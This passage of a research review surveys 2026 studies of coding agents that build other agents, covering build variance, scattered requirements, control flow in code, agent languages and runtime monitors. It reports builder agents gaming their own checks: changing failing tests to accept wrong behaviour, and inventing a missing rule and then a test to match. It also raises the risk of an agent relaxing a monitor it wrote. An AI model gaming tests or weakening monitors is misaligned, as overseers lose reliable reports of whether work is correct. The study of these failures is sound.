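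The prescribed design divided the work into eight responsibilities. For the slides, these included recording the source of each claim, planning the whole presentation before drawing any slide, and checking an image of every slide. This is sensible advice, but the score fell from 29.6 to 7.4. Perhaps the builder spent its effort setting up these parts instead of getting a simpler agent to work, but the experiment did not test this. The testing instruction required the builder to invent at least six cases and run its agent on them. Its effect on the average was within the normal variation between builds.

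That variation was large. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol extended a tutoring agent three times under the same conditions, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's three software-repair agents scored 0.0, 33.3 and 56.8. Three builds per condition can therefore reveal only large effects, and the main experiment's single builds do not reliably show which model is better at a particular task. A user who has the budget for several builds would probably benefit from them, but choosing the best one requires test cases that the models building the agents have not seen.

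### Whether the requirement is to blame

The held-out cases tested conditions that the requirement stated, so most of these failures were not caused by underspecification. The builders had the information they needed but did not turn it into a working agent. The four documents contain many interacting conditions and may still be ambiguous in places, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol drafted them before the researchers revised them, but that does not explain an agent that answers only two requests.

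It is hard to judge how bad the scores are because there is no reference solution to show what a skilled developer would score under the same limits. Later builds suggest that the tasks are not impossible. With 1,500 seconds per case and a modified requirement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's agents averaged 31.5 on the ten creation tasks, including 81.2 for answering questions about documents and 70.0 for database analysis. Their average on the sample cases was still much higher, at 70.3.

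A language model graded the creation and editing tasks, and it could have favoured builders from its own family. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the creation tasks but did not come first in them, so any such bias was not decisive. Many of the zeros came from automatic gates and did not depend on the grader. The small number of tasks and the choice of models are more serious limits. None of the builders used a Claude model, and GPT-5.6 Sol is older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

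### Requirements scattered through a company's records

A test with one of Anthropic's stronger models gave similar results. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build customer-service agents in 53 tasks. The coding agent must also find the requirements, which are spread over handbooks, emails, call recordings and spreadsheets. In some tasks, a simulated client knows further requirements and reveals them only when asked. The finished agent then serves simulated customers and must stay within a limit on average cost.

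The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced agents that handled 23.9% of the test conversations correctly. Agents built by an expert working with a model handled 82.2%, but the expert already had all the correct requirements. The best builder's overall score depends heavily on 35 banking tasks, where its agents scored only 5.9%, compared with 72.8% in retail, 55.9% for an airline and 48.2% in telecoms. The banking material contains 2,969 separate facts, while each of the other areas has 85 to 155. In the tasks that covered the whole banking business, the builders opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest.

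The builders asked the client few questions, and at most four in tasks where the client held 20 to 25 of the requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, builds with no questions averaged 0.16 and those with four or more averaged 0.50. The builders decided whether to ask, so other differences between the builds may explain part of this gap.

Unlike the prescribed design for slides, a one-line design hint improved the result. When Shi and colleagues told the builder of a telecoms agent to sort requests by purpose and review tool calls, the agent's score rose from 31% to 67%. Without hints, 92% of builds used a single loop in which the model chooses the next tool, so the hint may have worked because it suggested a design the builders rarely tried. Design advice seems to help when it addresses a specific weakness, but one experiment of each kind is not enough to establish a rule.

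Builders' own tests were often a weak safeguard. In six runs, the builder changed a failing test to accept the agent's wrong behaviour. One builder could not find a document that the records mentioned, so it made up the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. Tests written in good faith also miss many faults. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote tests from the written specifications of 165 applications. The evaluators then ran the tests on altered versions that each violated a requirement, and the best agent's tests detected 55% of them.

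### Keeping control flow in ordinary code

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame much of agents' unreliability on letting the model decide what happens next. They propose that an ordinary program should control the loops, branches and stopping rules, and call the model only where a step needs judgement or writing.

Their example is an agent that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. If the model runs the process, it may fetch a page twice, skip one or stop early. In their design, the program would look roughly like this, with `summarise` and `write_report` as the only calls to the model:

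```
summaries = []
for url in urls:
    page = fetch(url)
    summaries.append(summarise(page))
report = write_report(summaries)
```

The loop visits every page once, whatever the model writes. If the model made every decision itself, small error rates would add up, as they do with long lists of requirements. With independent errors and 99% accuracy per decision, it would make 100 decisions without a mistake in only about 37% of runs. A model can sometimes detect that it has skipped a page and go back, but a program that skips a page does so every time, which makes the error much easier to find by testing.

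The design also shortens the prompts. An agent that runs its own loop usually receives the full history at every step. In the proposed design, a finished function leaves only a short summary for its caller. Prompt length therefore depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps the agent has taken.

Qi and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps, while the best competitor on the public ranking reached 80.4% with up to 100 steps. These overall figures are not comparable. The new agent covered only three areas of the benchmark, and no weighting of those three areas produces both averages, so the competitor's figure probably includes other areas. A fairer comparison uses the same model and the same areas:

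| Area | Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 100 steps | Same model with control flow in code, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

The improvement is substantial, but the researchers took the competing scores from the ranking rather than rerunning those systems. They also did not test their agent with only the control flow removed, so other parts of its design may have contributed.

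They limit their claim to tasks with a known structure, and accept that a model may be better at directing open-ended research. Many commissioned agents do have a known structure, such as the steps for translating a PDF, but someone still has to write the program correctly. The builders in the AgentSWE experiments could put as much control flow in code as they liked, and much of what failed was that code. For example, Qwen3.6's database agent had all its logic in code, and the logic was wrong.

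A programming language designed for agents can prevent some of these mistakes. *Agent-Native by Design* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes Jac, an extension of Python in which the program defines the possible next steps and the model chooses among them. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants a coding agent to be able to explore the project again after a failed test. With LangGraph, a common agent framework, the developer has to add this option to the graph of steps, the list of permitted answers and the descriptions the model receives. If the developer does not update the permitted answers, the step exists but the model cannot select it, much like the unused capabilities in the editing tasks. In Jac, one line makes the step available in all three places.

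The researchers tested Jac with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 as builders. Across five applications, the builders used about half as many tokens with Jac as with OpenAI's standard programming library. In a second experiment, on safety, the builders had to make finished agents faster by sending a likely next request to the model before the current decision was complete. This is unsafe if preparing the request involves an action that the agent may take only after the decision. With the other tools, 10 of 25 attempts broke the safety rules, including all five for an email agent. Jac's compiler checks for this condition, and it correctly refused the change in the email case. The researchers were testing their own language and designed these checks for it, but the result suggests that rules built into a language can be more reliable than a builder's judgement.

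A language designed for defining agents cannot ensure that an agent does what the user wants. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested models on the language in which Salesforce customers define conversational agents. A program lists the agent's topics, permitted actions and safeguards, and the platform runs the conversation. In the best configuration, where Claude Opus 4.8 could run and revise its programs, the platform accepted 98% of them as valid, but only 37% passed all the tests of behaviour. For example, a valid program can still make the agent ask the customer to confirm a harmless lookup. Writing an agent from scratch was the hardest task. No model succeeded without tools, and no configuration with tools succeeded more than 16.7% of the time.

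The same study shows how much the wording of instructions can matter. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 33% of all tasks without instructions for the language, but 14% with one set of them. After the researchers reorganised the part about writing programs and cut that part's main file from 830 to 461 lines, the model passed 37%, so the rewrite mostly removed harm caused by the first version.

### Specifications for an agent's actions

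Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, argue that developers should specify what an agent may do and have software enforce it. An agent's behaviour depends on prompts, tools, memory and code together, so they propose stating the rules over a log of events, such as tool calls and their results. Let e₁, e₂, … be the events in the order they happen. A rule for a shop's refund agent could then be:

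if eᵢ = refund(order), then eⱼ = return received(order) for some j < i.

The rule does not depend on how the model reached its decision. Before the agent runs, software can verify that a refund cannot exceed the price of the order, that the order number comes from a real lookup, and that no path through the workflow leads to a refund before the return has arrived. It can also find mismatches between the agent's parts, such as a prompt that tells the agent to refund returned items when none of its tools can show whether an item has arrived.

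Other checks have to happen during the run. In one of the paper's examples, the agent looks up order 4821, checks the return policy and then tries to refund $127. A monitor has recorded from the lookup that the customer has not sent the item back, so it blocks the refund. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. A monitor has to block an action before it takes effect, because it cannot undo something like a sent email.

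Rules of this kind could catch several of the failures described above. A monitor could reject messages that arrive after a cancellation, or block a claim that changes are complete if the log contains none. It would be little help in judging whether a translation is faithful. *Agents as Software* is an essay proposing a research programme, and it includes no experiment measuring how many failures these methods would prevent.

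Barke and Murali discuss several unsolved problems, including that the same run can produce different logs. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between, and an agent passes a file it holds to a helper. The run obeys the rule if the log records the release before the helper starts, but breaks it if the release is recorded after the helper finishes. Similarly, in the earlier payment example, a rule against charging an order twice would miss the duplicate charge if the log recorded only confirmed payments, because the first payment's confirmation was lost.

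Some conditions, such as whether food is rotten, also need a model to judge them, and that judgement may be wrong. A rule covers only what its author thought of. An agent that may reply to emails could read a message, leak a password and then send a proper reply without breaking any rule about replies. Forbidding every action that is not explicitly allowed would stop this leak, but someone would then have to list everything the agent needs to do.

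Barke and Murali suggest that software could propose new rules from successful and failed runs, and that people could review those rules before use. The review matters even more if a coding agent writes both an agent and its monitor, because the coding agent could relax a rule that the agent it wrote keeps breaking. Some of the builders in Shi and colleagues' experiment relaxed their tests in a similar way.
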